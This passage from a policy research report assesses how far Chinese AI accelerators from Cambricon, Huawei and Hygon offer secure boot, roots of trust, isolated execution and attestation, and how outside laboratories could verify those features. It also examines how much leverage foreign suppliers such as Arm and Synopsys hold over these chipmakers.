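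This is at most weak evidence that the card lacks secure boot, because a manual about voltages, pins and cooling is unlikely to describe a boot chain. The manual also dates from June 2021, so it can't show what the newer Siyuan 590 and 690 contain.

The host might make up for some missing features. The MLU370-M8 can appear as four virtual devices, and a Kunpeng server could in principle shield the card from the rest of the host's software. This would not confirm that the card is genuine.

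### What Cambricon tells its investors

Cambricon's annual report for 2025, *2025年年度报告* (2026), lists fourteen classes of core technology, including processor architecture, instruction sets, compilers and drivers. None is for security. The closest is virtualisation software, which splits one chip among several virtual machines or containers. Cambricon describes the resulting virtual chips as secure and well isolated. Such isolation normally protects customers from one another, but it may give them no protection from the machine's administrator.

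Cambricon held 1,734 granted patents at the end of 2025, including three for virtualisation software. The totals for the patent classes add up to 1,600, so at least 134 patents are in none of them. Patents on boot security or device keys could be among these unclassified patents or in a broad class such as chip design.

### A standard that Cambricon helped write

Cambricon's staff must at least know about these features, because the company helped draft the *Technical Specification for Security of Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Chips in Data Centers* (2025), a standard from the Cyber Security Association of China (CSAC). The other drafters include Huawei and the smaller chipmakers Enflame, Iluvatar and Alibaba's T-Head. The standard took effect on 28 May 2026. Testers judge a chip's compliance only by the standard's requirements, not its recommendations.

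| Required | Recommended |
|---|---|
| A unique identifier | An identity certificate based on a hardware root of trust |
| Checks on the origin and integrity of firmware upgrades | The same checks on firmware at every start |
| A block on returning to older firmware | A built-in root key |
| Protected storage on the chip for keys | A hardware TEE for models and data |
| A way to close debugging interfaces | Resistance to side channels and induced faults |

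A chip can therefore comply without secure boot. If the chip checks firmware only during an upgrade, an owner who found a way to write altered firmware directly to the card's memory might never trigger the check. A plain serial number, like the one on the MLU370-M8, would probably satisfy the requirement for a unique identifier, because the maker only has to document the identifier or show that a command can read it.

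Even a chip that followed every recommendation might be unable to attest. CSAC defines a hardware root of trust as something that provides verifiable measurement, but no item in the standard calls for the chip to sign a report of the firmware it has loaded. In the identity test, the tester requests a certificate chain and checks that it is valid.

The standard doesn't show what any maker has shipped, but the split between the two columns may reflect what the drafters' chips could do in 2025, since companies seldom vote for a requirement that their own products fail. In January 2026, the national cybersecurity standards committee adopted a practice guide on the security functions of AI chips, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2026).

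### TensorTEE, a design for a CPU and an NPU together

*TensorTEE* (Han, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a much more ambitious form of protection, a TEE that covers both a host processor and an NPU. Four of its fourteen authors list both Cambricon and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' computing institute as affiliations.

The design is for training split between the CPU and the NPU. The NPU runs the model forward and backward and sends the results to the CPU, which updates the weights and sends them back. Han and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the operating system and can tap the wires to the memory chips, which is roughly the position of a data centre's owner. They exclude attacks that use timing, power consumption or electromagnetic signals.

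Both chips encrypt whatever they write to memory outside the chip, and they attach a tag to detect changes:

ciphertext = AES( key, address ‖ version number ) ⊕ data

tag = H( second key, ciphertext ‖ address ‖ version number )

The symbol ⊕ means combining two strings bit by bit. The version number goes up with every write. If an attacker puts back an old ciphertext with its old tag, the chip recomputes the tag with the current version number and finds a mismatch.

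Looking up the version numbers adds a lot of overhead. A CPU with protection like Intel's SGX stores a 7-byte version number for every 64-byte block, plus a tree of hashes to protect those numbers. An array of one mebibyte (1,048,576 bytes) has 16,384 blocks, so its version numbers take up another 112 kibibytes. But AI programs mostly work on large arrays, called tensors, and usually rewrite a whole tensor at a time. All its blocks then have the same version number, so the chip needs to store only one for the whole tensor.

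Earlier NPU designs already did this, but CPUs did not, so neither chip could read data that the other had encrypted for its own memory. They had to decrypt and re-encrypt everything they exchanged. In simulations of one such system, communication rose from 12% of the running time without protection to 53% with it. TensorTEE makes the two formats match:

1. The CPU and the NPU each produce a report on their protected program, check each other's report and agree on a shared key.
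2. A new circuit in the CPU's memory controller recognises tensors from the pattern of memory requests and keeps one version number for each on the chip.
3. The NPU keeps one tag per tensor and starts computing before it has finished checking the tag. It marks the results as unverified and holds them back from the CPU until the check succeeds. It always checks program code before running it.
4. Encrypted tensors move directly from one chip's memory to the other's, while the version numbers and tags travel through a separate encrypted channel.

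Han and colleagues simulated the training of twelve language models with 117 million to 6.7 billion parameters. Training with TensorTEE was on average 4.0 times as fast as with the older kind of protection and 2.1% slower than with no protection. TensorTEE's main additions would need about 24 kilobytes of on-chip storage.

The researchers simulated an NPU modeled on Google's TPUv3 and compared its speed with that of an Nvidia A100. They tested no Cambricon chip, so these results are not evidence about Cambricon's products. Cambricon also could not build TensorTEE alone, because the design changes the CPU's memory controller and Cambricon sells no server CPUs. It would need the cooperation of a company that does, such as Hygon or Huawei.

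A foreign verifier would need more than TensorTEE. The simulations covered one CPU with one NPU, not a cluster. TensorTEE also does not specify who would issue the certificates behind the two chips' reports.

### The smaller makers

Seven other Chinese companies sell AI accelerators that could be installed in the same data centres. T-Head belongs to Alibaba and Kunlunxin to Baidu. The table below combines the May 2026 certification list, as Li reported it, with the drafters named in the November 2025 standard. The last column covers root of trust, secure boot, TEE and attestation.

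| Maker | Chips on the state list, May 2026 | Helped draft the CSAC standard | The four features |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-Head | Zhenwu M530 and M890 | Yes | Not searched |
| Biren | Biren 166 | No | Not searched |
| MetaX | MXC600 | No | Not searched |
| Moore Threads | PH100 | No | Not searched |
| Iluvatar | KCC-V100X | Yes | Not searched |
| Enflame | None | Yes | Not searched |
| Kunlunxin | None | No | Not searched |

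"Not searched" is not evidence that a chip has or lacks a feature, and the makers' own documents may describe all four features. The middle columns do not settle the question either, because a place on the state list does not show which security features a chip has, and a company can help write a standard before its own chips meet the recommendations.

### Why Cambricon may have published so little

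Cambricon was founded in March 2016 and is about as old as Hygon, which has been more open about its accelerators. Cambricon's youth alone is therefore a poor explanation for why it has been less open. However, Hygon started from AMD's designs, while Cambricon had to develop its own, and 2025 was Cambricon's first profitable year.

There is better evidence that Cambricon puts speed and software first. It spent about 1.17 billion yuan on research and development in 2025, nearly all of it on three projects: data-centre chips, system software and hardware platforms. The stated goals are computing power, memory, ease of programming and compatibility with common servers. The next processor architecture is supposed to improve flexibility, performance, power consumption and chip area. Nothing in these goals suggests that customers are asking for attestation, though a company may leave security work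 out of a summary for shareholders.

Cambricon also has few large customers. Its top five accounted for 88.66% of sales in 2025, and almost all sales were inside China. It could therefore easily supply security documents under contract and publish nothing, but whether it does so is unknown.

Buyers who accept a state certificate may have less reason to ask for technical documents. Li describes certification as a passport into critical sectors. A maker can also satisfy testers privately, because several of the CSAC standard's test methods have the tester review a technical description from the maker and don't require the maker to publish it. But DIGITIMES reports that the state scheme did not cover AI chips until May 2026, so state certification cannot explain much about the years before 2026. Cambricon was not on the first list, and its revenue had already grown more than fivefold in 2025.

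Some direct evidence suggests that sanctions make Cambricon secretive. Cambricon and several of its subsidiaries are on the US Entity List, and it warns investors that this threatens its supplies. It says it has withheld information that could harm the company if disclosed, as stock-exchange rules allow. It does not name the supplier that received 55% of its purchasing budget, and its list of launched data-centre chips ends with the Siyuan 370, omitting the 590 and 690. It might well withhold details of a boot chain too, especially if they would identify a foreign circuit design inside the chip. However, Cambricon has not publicly linked sanctions to its silence about a boot chain.

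The features may also be missing or immature. In June 2025, 李, the Huawei security specialist, also counted the passing of trust from one component to the next among China's major gaps, though that judgement was about the whole industry, not Cambricon specifically. Whether the features are missing or only undocumented would matter in a negotiation, because Cambricon could hand over existing documents in a few days, while adding a missing root of trust would probably require a new chip.

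## How far can outsiders check these claims?

Most of the evidence so far comes from the vendors, but outsiders can examine the hardware themselves. A laboratory that has a card can open it, photograph the silicon, study the firmware and test how it boots. Laboratories have already opened several Ascend chips, mainly to find out who manufactured them.

### The Ascend teardowns

In a teardown, a laboratory opens a product and identifies its parts, including the dies, the separate pieces of silicon inside a chip's package. TechInsights, a Canadian company that specialises in this work, has examined the original Ascend 910 and both its successors.

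| Chip | Findings public since | Maker of the compute die | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910 | July 2024 | TSMC | HBM2 connections; maker not stated |
| Ascend 910B | October 2024 | TSMC | Not reported |
| Ascend 910C | October 2025 | TSMC | HBM2E from Samsung in one sample, from SK Hynix in another |

TechInsights examined an original 910 from an Atlas 300T accelerator card. It mapped the blocks on the die and identified the manufacturing process as N7+, from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. This was expected, because TSMC openly made the chip until September 2020, when new US rules stopped it from supplying Huawei without a licence.

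Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) cited anonymous sources who said a teardown of the 910B showed that TSMC had made the chip. TSMC replied that it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020. According to The Japan Times (2024), TechInsights told TSMC about the chip before publishing, and TSMC then notified the US Commerce Department.

TechInsights (2025) announced in August that it had finished its first analyses of the 910C. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that TechInsights later said multiple samples contained dies made by TSMC. The full Bloomberg article says that each 910C combines two 910B dies, and that Huawei obtained millions of dies through Sophgo, which did not tell TSMC who would receive them. The research firm SemiAnalysis put the stockpile at about 2.9 million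 dies. TrendForce, a market research firm, cites sources of the Washington think tank CSIS for a lower figure of more than 2 million, enough for a million 910Cs.

The public accounts do not explain how TechInsights recognised TSMC's work. Laboratories usually measure the spacing of the wires, the stack of metal layers and the size of the memory cells, then compare them with those of chips of known origin. SemiAnalysis has opened its own teardown lab, and its first subject was Huawei's Kirin 9030, made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* (James, 2026) reports that the lab measured a wire spacing of 32.5 nanometres. For the 910C, TSMC itself all but confirmed TechInsights' identification. It said the dies appeared to be the ones TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, and that it had since stopped making that chip.

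A chip factory needs a die's complete layout to make it. If the 910B's boot ROM is on the compute die, its code is probably part of that layout, and TSMC may still have a copy. TSMC would not necessarily have the device keys, because makers normally burn those into fuses after the silicon is finished. A verifier who obtained the layout could compare a sample chip with it, though TSMC's duties to its customer might prevent it from sharing the layout.

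Examining one card also gives only weak evidence about others. Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C* reports that Huawei also produces the 910C at SMIC. Moving a design between factories normally requires a new layout, so two cards sold as 910Cs could differ in their security circuits too.

### What a microscope cannot show

Outsiders first have to work out which die to examine. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* describes the original 910 as having a compute die, a separate input/output die, four memory stacks and two blank dies. Outsiders who map only the compute die could miss a root of trust on the input/output die.

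If a laboratory found a block with its own small processor, ROM, working memory and fuses, that would be good evidence that the designers included an HSM. The laboratory still would not know the keys. Only some kinds of fuse look different after burning, and a chip can store its secret in encrypted form. Each chip should also have a different secret, so reading one would expose only that chip. The hash of the maker's root public key would be more useful to find, because it should be the same on every chip of a model.

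A photograph of the die would not show most of the firmware, which is stored in flash memory outside the die and, in Huawei's case, is partly encrypted. But the factory fixes the boot ROM code in the silicon, where a patient laboratory can sometimes photograph it bit by bit. If Huawei published that code, an outside laboratory could check it against a chip bought on the open market.

A fuse setting usually determines whether secure boot is on. Makers often leave the check off until late in production because they need to run unsigned test code on early samples. Two chips with identical circuits can therefore start differently, and a laboratory that has ground one down layer by layer to image it can no longer start it to see whether the check is on. Imaging can help search for hidden malicious circuits, but only if the laboratory has a trusted copy of the design for comparison.

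### Testing a card that still works

Outsiders can infer parts of a chip's internal layout by timing programs that run on it. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, tested an Ascend 950PR with 28 cube cores, which multiply matrices. They ran chains of memory reads in which each read supplies the address of the next, so the chip must finish one read before starting another. The average delay was 182 nanoseconds with 56 copies of the program and 391 with 64. The jump suggests that the chip has 56 vector cores, which do other arithmetic, and that the last eight copies had to wait for a free core. This count fits their finding that each of the 28 cube cores shares a subsystem with two vector cores. By comparing delays across memory addresses, they also sorted the cores into two groups that matched the chip's two dies.

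In a study of performance, Shan and Patel found that the 950PR has AI CPUs. Huawei's Zurich prototype used the AI CPUs on the 910A to decrypt models and check operators, so the newer chip has at least one of the parts that the prototype's isolation design needs.

A similar approach could test secure boot:

1. Copy the firmware from the card's flash memory with a chip programmer.
2. Change one byte that should not affect operation, such as a letter in an error message, and correct any ordinary checksum.
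3. Write the altered firmware to the flash memory and switch the card on.
4. Restore the original and check that the card starts again.

If the card rejects the altered copy of the firmware and then accepts the original, it very likely checks a signature or a secret-key tag. If it starts with the altered copy, it does not enforce secure boot on the part that was changed. The altered copy needs a corrected checksum because a card without any security would also reject a copy that looked damaged. The test needs a chip programmer because an installation program on the host might do the checking instead of the card.

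Encryption makes the result harder to interpret. Changing one byte of an encrypted image can garble a whole block, and the card might then crash without having checked the signature. The laboratory would have to alter an unencrypted part of the image or find an error code that distinguishes a failed signature check from a crash.

Outsiders can do some firmware analysis without changing the card. On Kunpeng, the BaseBIOS header contains Huawei's root public key. Finding the same header format and key in an Ascend firmware image would be evidence that both chips use the same boot design, but it would not prove that the Ascend chip checks the key.

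A status message such as "secure boot enabled" is weaker evidence than any of these tests. Huawei's *Importance and Value of Trusted Computing* explains that firmware can restrict the software above it, but not vice versa. A management program on the host displays whatever status the firmware reports, and malicious firmware could report a false one.

### Getting a representative sample

On 9 October 2025, China made this work harder by putting TechInsights, the outside company that knows Ascend best, on its unreliable entity list. The listing bars TechInsights from doing business with organisations or individuals in China, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Blacklists Researcher That Exposed Huawei Chip Secrets* (2025). China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) accused TechInsights and other listed companies of military-technical cooperation with Taiwan and of helping foreign governments suppress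 Chinese enterprises. Global Trade Alert, a database of trade measures, records that the listing also covers nine subsidiaries, and it gives no revocation date.

Laboratories may be able to buy newer chips in South Korea. Uko (2026), in *China's Huawei to enter South Korean AI chip market*, reports that Huawei plans to sell Ascend 950 systems there, but those systems are clusters of up to 8,192 accelerators, and a laboratory wants only a few cards.

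A card bought in Seoul may also differ from those in a Chinese data centre. Shan and Patel report many variants of the 950PR and 950DT, with different numbers of cores and amounts of memory, and fuse settings could vary as well. Under an agreement, inspectors could avoid this problem by choosing cards at random from the data centre itself. If a fraction f of the cards have altered security settings, the chance that n random cards include none of them is about

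(1 − f)ⁿ

If 5% of the cards are altered and inspectors test 60 at random, the chance that they find no altered card is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. The calculation assumes that inspectors know about all the cards and that their test always detects the alteration. It also does not cover reports forged on a laptop with Huawei's root key, which involve no card.

### Vulnerability records and independent research

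A public report of a way to bypass secure boot would show that the chip had the feature, that somebody had tested it, and that it had failed in at least one version. A lack of such reports is much harder to interpret, because the firmware may be sound, few researchers may have had a card to attack, or the maker may have fixed flaws without announcing them.

We have not yet searched the vulnerability databases for Ascend firmware and drivers, or looked for independent attacks on Ascend's boot chain or isolation, so the lack of examples here is not evidence that none exist. Any search will need to filter out results about the smartphones Huawei once sold under the Ascend name.

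Research on Huawei's phones might be relevant to Kunpeng. Huawei's *Feature Description* for its TrustZone kit says the secure operating system on its servers had nearly ten years of commercial use on phones, with more than 100 million users. Phones are cheap and easy to buy, so researchers have had a better chance to study that system than an Ascend accelerator. A flaw in the phone version could also be in the server version, although Huawei has adapted the software for data centres.

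### Evaluations and official filings

A laboratory working with the maker's permission can see what no teardown would reveal, including source code and internal design documents. The Dutch evaluations of Huawei's boot code are the best example, but the public gets only a summary, and the certificates do not mention any Ascend chip. sec-certs, an index of security certificates, also lists a certificate, valid until November 2027, for iBMC 3.03.00.21, the management software on Huawei's servers. This certificate is evidence about that version of the server-board software, not about the accelerator.

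Official filings can be reliable on what the regulator asks about. But the rules behind Cambricon's card manual and annual report do not appear to require a description of the boot chain, so a maker can comply fully without describing it.

### What does China's state list certify?

The China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center (CNITSEC) and the National Secrecy Science and Technology Evaluation Center jointly published the "secure and reliable" list of 26 May 2026. The list includes Huawei's two chips, the six from smaller makers, and Hygon's DCU-3G. All nine certificates are valid for three years. According to Li, Huawei's and T-Head's chips are graded Level I.

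Cambricon, Enflame and Kunlunxin are missing from the "secure and reliable" list. Tom's Hardware's *China adds homegrown AI chips to 'secure and reliable' procurement list* cites an anonymous source who said makers choose whether to submit their chips, so a missing chip has not necessarily failed. Beijing had added both Cambricon and Huawei to a separate government procurement list in December 2025.

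The chips had to pass tests under requirements called Anke V3.0. These requirements have no known public text for AI chips, but two related documents give an idea of what they may cover. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted CNITSEC Safety and Reliability Assessment Work Guide for IT Products (Trial)* summarises the centres' 2024 guide for processors, operating systems and databases. The guide covers a product's whole life, from research to after-sales maintenance, and concentrates on core technology, safety assurance and sustainable development.

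The second document is a national standard for judging whether a processor is "safe and controllable". *Information security technology Information technology product safety and controllable evaluation indicators* covers design, manufacture, packaging, testing and service, and leaves the processor's own security functions to other standards. There is no evidence that the centres used this standard for AI chips, but it shows that "safe" in such a scheme can mean something close to "under Chinese control".

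The state certificates are therefore probably better evidence about control of the design and supply than about roots of trust. The "safety assurance" part of the evaluation might still include tests of secure boot or key storage, but only the V3.0 requirements or a test report could show whether it does.

If the centres care about supply, it is also odd that they approved the Ascend 910, since TSMC made the dies for the original version. They may have tested a version made in China, or they may accept foreign manufacture of a Chinese design. "Ascend 910" could also cover the 910B and 910C, but Li does not specify.

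### Reading the makers' own documents

Vendor documents are the most detailed sources but the least independent. They are most useful when their claims are specific enough to test. A laboratory can test almost nothing in a phrase like "resists physical tampering", but it can test several details in Huawei's description of the Kunpeng boot, which has a key hash in eFuse and a public key in a file header.

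The exact wording of Huawei's statements also matters. When Bloomberg asked about the TSMC die in 2024, Huawei said it "has never launched the 910B chip". But the chip was in servers by 2022, and Baidu ordered more than 1,000 in 2023. Huawei had held no official launch event, so its answer may have been literally true. Similarly, a statement that Ascend "supports" secure boot could be true of a chip with the feature switched off.

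### How strong is the evidence for each feature?

The grades below estimate how likely it is that an ordinary data-centre accelerator now on sale has each feature. "High" means outsiders can check much of the evidence with public tools. "Medium" means the maker's claim has some technical support from other sources. "Low" means the evidence is an unsupported claim or an indirect clue. "Unknown" means there is too little evidence to judge.

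| Maker | Feature | Best evidence | Confidence | Test on a purchased card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | Secure boot from a hardware root of trust | White paper; Dutch evaluation of related boot code | Medium | Write altered firmware to flash and see whether the card starts |
| Huawei | Block on old firmware | Documented for related firmware; Huawei Cloud's installation rule | Medium | Update the card, then write an older signed version directly to flash |
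| Huawei | DICE keys | Named in the white paper | Low | Compare the card's keys and certificates before and after a firmware update |
| Huawei | Isolated execution | 910A prototype; white paper on NPU TEE | Low for cards as sold | Start a protected job and try to read its memory from the host |
| Huawei | Signed report from the NPU | White paper | Low | Request two reports with different nonces and check both signatures |
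| Hygon | Signed report from the DCU | Public checking code, csv-rs | High for supported models | Run the code with a fresh nonce |
| Hygon | Firmware hash in that report | Name and length of one field | Low | Compare the field before and after a firmware update |
| Hygon | Secure boot on the DCU | General claim of "trusted computing" | Low | Write altered firmware to flash and see whether the card starts |
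| Hygon | Isolated execution on the DCU | General claim of "confidential computing" | Low | Start a protected job and try to read its memory from the host |
| Cambricon | Secure boot | No description found | Unknown | Write altered firmware to flash and see whether the card starts |
| Cambricon | Device key and signed report | Helped draft a standard that recommends identity certificates | Unknown | Search the driver and management tools for a command that returns a certificate or signature |
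| Cambricon | Isolated execution | Simulated research design only | Unknown | Try to read a running job's memory from the host |

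## Does reliance on Arm and interface designs give foreign companies or governments leverage?

Chinese AI chips contain parts that foreign companies designed. If the chips lack a feature that a verifier needs, a government might try to get it by pressuring those suppliers. The best-known supplier is Arm, a British company whose processor designs are in nearly all smartphones. Two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, sell designs for many of the circuits that connect a chip to its memory and to other chips. The suppliers' leverage depends on what they provide and whether the Chinese maker will need more of it.

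### What a chipmaker can license

These companies sell IP cores, which are ready-made circuit designs for use inside another company's chip. Cambricon both buys and sells them. Cambricon's *2022 年度向特定对象发行 A 股股票募集说明书* (2022), a prospectus for a share sale, explains how the company licenses its small AI processors to makers of chips for phones and other devices. Cambricon helps the customer build the design into a chip, and charges a fixed fee for delivering the design and a further fee for each chip the customer sells. Cambricon can't take the design back after delivery.

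Four kinds of design matter for attestation:

- An instruction set is the list of commands that a processor understands. A licence for one lets the buyer design its own processor cores, but does not include a finished circuit.
- A finished core is a complete processor design that the buyer places in its chip.
- A security design such as TrustZone or CCA is a set of rules for keeping programs apart. The buyer needs matching circuits both in the core and in the parts of the chip that control memory.
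- Interface circuits connect the chip to a PCIe slot, to memory or to other chips. Each has a controller, which handles the protocol, and a physical layer, which drives the wires. Engineers have to design the physical layer for one particular manufacturing process.

| Design | Ascend | Hygon | Cambricon | Chinese substitute in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction set | Arm, for the general-purpose cores | x86 for the processors; unknown for the DCU | Its own, for AI work | LoongArch |
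| Finished core | Unknown | Derived from AMD's Zen | Probably Arm's | XuanTie C950 |
| Security design | Arm's on the Kunpeng host; unknown on the NPU | Derived from AMD's | Unknown | Hygon's CSV3; Huawei's HSM |
| Interface circuits | Huawei's own link between chips; unknown for PCIe | Probably AMD's at first | Probably from Cadence and Synopsys, as of 2022 | Huawei's UnifiedBus; partial for PCIe |

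The best evidence of reliance is for Cambricon. The company says in its prospectus that it bought chip IP and design software mainly from Cadence, Synopsys and Arm, and warns that it could not replace some suppliers quickly or cheaply. It planned to spend about 432 million yuan on IP and design software for three projects, or 16% of their total cost. Cambricon does not say what each company supplied, but Arm mainly sells processor cores, so Cambricon's chips probably contained some Arm cores for control tasks.

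ArterisIP's announcement *Cambricon为其机器学习SoC授权使用Arteris FlexNoC互连IP* (2017) adds that Cambricon licensed the American company's on-chip network, which carries data between the blocks of a chip. Both documents are old, and the US put Cambricon on its Entity List in December 2022, the month of the prospectus. It is unknown which foreign designs are in the Siyuan 590 and 690.

Huawei's Zurich researchers described the AI CPUs on the Ascend 910A as Arm cores. Tomás's *Arm to continue supplying Huawei with mobile chip designs* cites a Reuters report that the Ascend 910 uses Arm's architecture. Huawei designed the AI cores itself. The Ascend 950PR also has AI CPUs, but it is unclear whether Huawei designed their cores or bought them.

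### How good are the Chinese substitutes?

China has its own instruction set, LoongArch, which the processor company Loongson introduced in 2020 (Loongson, *LoongArch*). Alibaba offers a finished core, the XuanTie C950, based on the open RISC-V instruction set. CNX Software's *Alibaba XuanTie C950* (2026) lists support for virtual machines and for Smmtt, a RISC-V extension that restricts which memory each part of the software can reach. On paper, this core could therefore replace an Arm core in an accelerator and perform some of its isolation functions.

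Switching away from Arm is easier for an accelerator than for a server processor. Customers have years of software compiled for the Arm instructions that Huawei's Kunpeng server processors run. An accelerator's maker writes most of the software for its control cores, so Huawei could change those cores in Ascend without most customers noticing.

Interface circuits are harder to replace because their physical layer has to be designed for the factory's manufacturing process. A Synopsys brochure (2025) lists PCIe designs for processes from 65 nanometres down to 2, with versions up to PCIe 7.0 and add-on modules that encrypt the link. Chinese companies such as Innosilicon also sell interface circuits, but it is unclear whether any offers the newest PCIe versions with encryption for a Chinese factory's process.

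Huawei has avoided part of this problem by designing its own links. Converge Digest describes Huawei's UnifiedBus 2.0 as an open protocol that can connect more than 10,000 NPUs. Li reported in *Huawei Ascend 950 to feature in-house HBM in 2026* that Huawei also planned to use its own high-bandwidth memory in the 950PR. The chip has since gone on sale, according to DIGITIMES's *Huawei's Ascend 950PR debuts with nearly 3x H20 performance*. If Huawei develops the memory itself, it may well have designed the memory controller too, but that is an inference.

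### What happened when Arm cut Huawei off

An Arm architecture licence lets the holder design its own cores for Arm's instruction set, which few companies can do well. TechNode's *What the new Arm v9 architecture means for China* (2021) named only Huawei and the server-chip designer Phytium as Chinese holders of such a licence for Armv8, the version before Armv9.

In May 2019, after the US government restricted American companies' business with Huawei, Arm told its staff to stop working with it. According to Fudzilla, a technology news site, Arm feared that its designs contained American technology because it had offices in five US states. Huawei had described the loss of Arm's designs as "an insurmountable obstacle", but its rotating chairman, Guo Ping, said that Huawei's licence was perpetual.

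The break lasted only a few months. *ARM Officially Announces It Will Continue to Supply Huawei and HiSilicon* (Klaehne, 2019) quotes a marketing director at Arm China who said that Arm's technology came from the UK and that US restrictions did not affect it. HiSilicon is Huawei's chip-design unit. Tomás reports that Arm reached the same conclusion about Armv8 and its successor after a legal review.

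Huawei launched the Ascend 910 in August 2019, while Arm's break with the company was in force. Huawei had presumably finished the design before May, so the launch shows only that Arm could not recall what it had already delivered. A few months was too short to show how a long break would affect new designs. Huawei suffered much more in 2020, when US rules stopped TSMC from making its chips.

Huawei has since designed more of its own parts. Its latest phone chip reportedly has Huawei's own LinxiCore processor cores, graphics and neural unit (Antipov 2026, *Ни американского CPU, ни GPU, ни NPU*). Huawei says the chip has no American-made components (Amir 2026, *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made*). Both claims could be true while Huawei still uses Arm, because cores Huawei designs itself could still run Arm's instructions, and Arm is British.

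The pressure of 2019 probably sped up this work but did not start it. Huawei had already announced the Kunpeng 920 server processor, with cores of its own design, in January of that year.

### How did the Kunpeng 950 come to offer CCA?

According to Arm, CCA requires an Armv9 processor with the Realm Management Extension. Huawei's Armv8 licence may therefore not cover it.

When Arm launched Armv9 in 2021, it said it could supply the architecture to Huawei. Caixin Global's *Arm says its latest chip architecture could be made available to Huawei* (2021) quotes Ian Smythe, an Arm vice president, as saying that Armv9 contained some American intellectual property, but less than 25%. US export rules generally cover a foreign product sent to China only if controlled American content exceeds 25% of its value. The South China Morning Post reported that Arm had reviewed Armv9 and found it outside the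 US rules.

No known public document confirms that Huawei signed an Armv9 licence. TechNode noticed that Huawei and Phytium were not among the partners quoted at the Armv9 launch. But Huawei says the Kunpeng 950 uses the Armv9 Realm world, so the chip must implement the extension that provides it, or something very close. Huawei most likely obtained a licence after 2019 without announcing it. It could also have worked from Arm's published specifications without resolving the legal question.

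The Kunpeng 950 may not be the only Chinese processor to use Armv9. Tom's Hardware's *China bypasses US GPU bans with 1.54-exaflops 'LineShine' supercomputer* describes a machine in Shenzhen with 40,960 Armv9 processors. The supercomputing centre has not said who designed them, though one analyst attributes them to Huawei.

Huawei also did not fall far behind other Arm customers. Converge Digest's summary of Huawei's roadmap scheduled the Kunpeng 950 for the first quarter of 2026, about five years after Arm introduced CCA. Fujitsu, which faces no such restrictions, was still calling its own CCA processor "next-generation" in October 2025 (Meunier, 2025, *How Fujitsu implemented confidential computing on FUJITSU-MONAKA with Arm CCA*).

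### Export rules for finished cores and for factories

Governments have been stricter about finished high-end cores than about Arm's instruction set. In December 2022, the Financial Times reported that Arm would not sell its Neoverse V cores, its fastest server designs, to Alibaba because it expected the US and UK to refuse export licences. Such restrictions hurt companies that buy finished cores much more than they hurt Huawei, which designs its own.

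Foreign designs below the 25% threshold can still come under US rules. The foreign direct product rule covers certain products made abroad with American technology or software, even if they contain very little American content. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the US kept the worldwide version of this rule for advanced computing when it revised its controls in November 2026. The revision also makes it harder for chip factories and packaging companies to show that advanced chips from unapproved designers fall outside the strictest controls.

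The US government therefore has more influence over a factory such as TSMC than over a licence Huawei already holds, but this influence is weaker when a Chinese factory makes the chip.

Arm's influence in China goes through Arm China, a company it does not control. Arm describes it as an independent company with a majority of Chinese investors, and as the only channel through which it licenses designs to Chinese customers. When Arm China's board appointed two new chief executives, the Shenzhen authorities had to register one of them as the company's legal representative. If the British government told Arm to attach governance conditions to its Chinese licences, Arm China would probably have to negotiate them, and Chinese authorities could make that difficult.

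### Which licensed parts does an attestation depend on?

The chipmaker controls the fuses, the boot code and the root key. It could license security circuits from Synopsys or another supplier, including even the block that stores the keys, but it would still put in its own keys, and the licensor would have no copy. Arm could not sign a report on behalf of an Ascend chip or revoke the chip's certificate.

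Licensed designs have more effect on whether an attestation report is accurate. A flaw in TrustZone, CCA or a memory management unit might let the chip's owner change a workload after the chip has measured it.

PCIe and memory controllers also matter after the attestation report. The PCIe standard includes IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption), which encrypts the packets between host and accelerator and detects changes to them. Once the host has authenticated the accelerator with SPDM, the two chips agree on temporary link keys, which the licensed controller handles. A memory controller can similarly encrypt any data it sends off the chip.

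A maker that could not buy an encrypting PCIe controller could still build an accelerator that signs attestation reports, but it would have more trouble protecting the data on the PCIe link. Software encryption is possible, though on Huawei's 910A it was far too slow for the links between chips.

### How much pressure could a supplier apply?

A supplier has the most influence over designs it has not yet delivered. It can withhold the next version of an instruction set, a faster PCIe controller or a physical layer for a new factory process. It can also stop helping with verification, the testing of a design before manufacture. Synopsys sells simulated PCIe devices for this purpose. Without them, a maker would have to write its own or risk finding errors in finished silicon, where they cost far more to fix.

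Judging by its 2022 prospectus, Cambricon is the most exposed of the three makers, but it has kept releasing chips and growing since the US listed it. It may have used designs it already owned, found Chinese suppliers, or received some foreign products under licence. In any of these cases, the listing would not have given the US a veto over Cambricon's products.

Huawei depends less on finished cores and has its own links between chips. Its HSM almost certainly uses RISC-V, so the part most important to attestation probably needs nothing from Arm. Hygon has worked without new AMD designs since 2019 and added CSV3 on its own. Losing a supplier could still slow all three companies, especially when they move to a new manufacturing process.

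Pressure would also be slow to take effect, because designers need years to turn a new architecture into a server chip, as the gap between CCA's introduction and the Kunpeng 950 suggests. If Arm withheld its next security design today, buyers might not notice the difference until around 2030. Huawei could use that time to develop a replacement, and chips already in data centres would keep working.

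Withholding updates to punish a Chinese maker could make verification harder. A licensor that finds a flaw in its memory protection normally tells its customers and offers a correction. If it withheld both from the maker, the maker's next chips might still have the flaw. A foreign verifier would then have less reason to believe the chips' reports, which the licensor's own government wanted as evidence.

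Offering access might work better than threatening to cut it off. A government could approve sales of newer interface designs, or production at a foreign factory, in exchange for an attestation feature and inspections. A Chinese chipmaker would have some reason to accept if the offer saved it years of work. But it would fear becoming dependent again, and Beijing might forbid the deal.

### Could a licensor require, block or inspect a governance feature?

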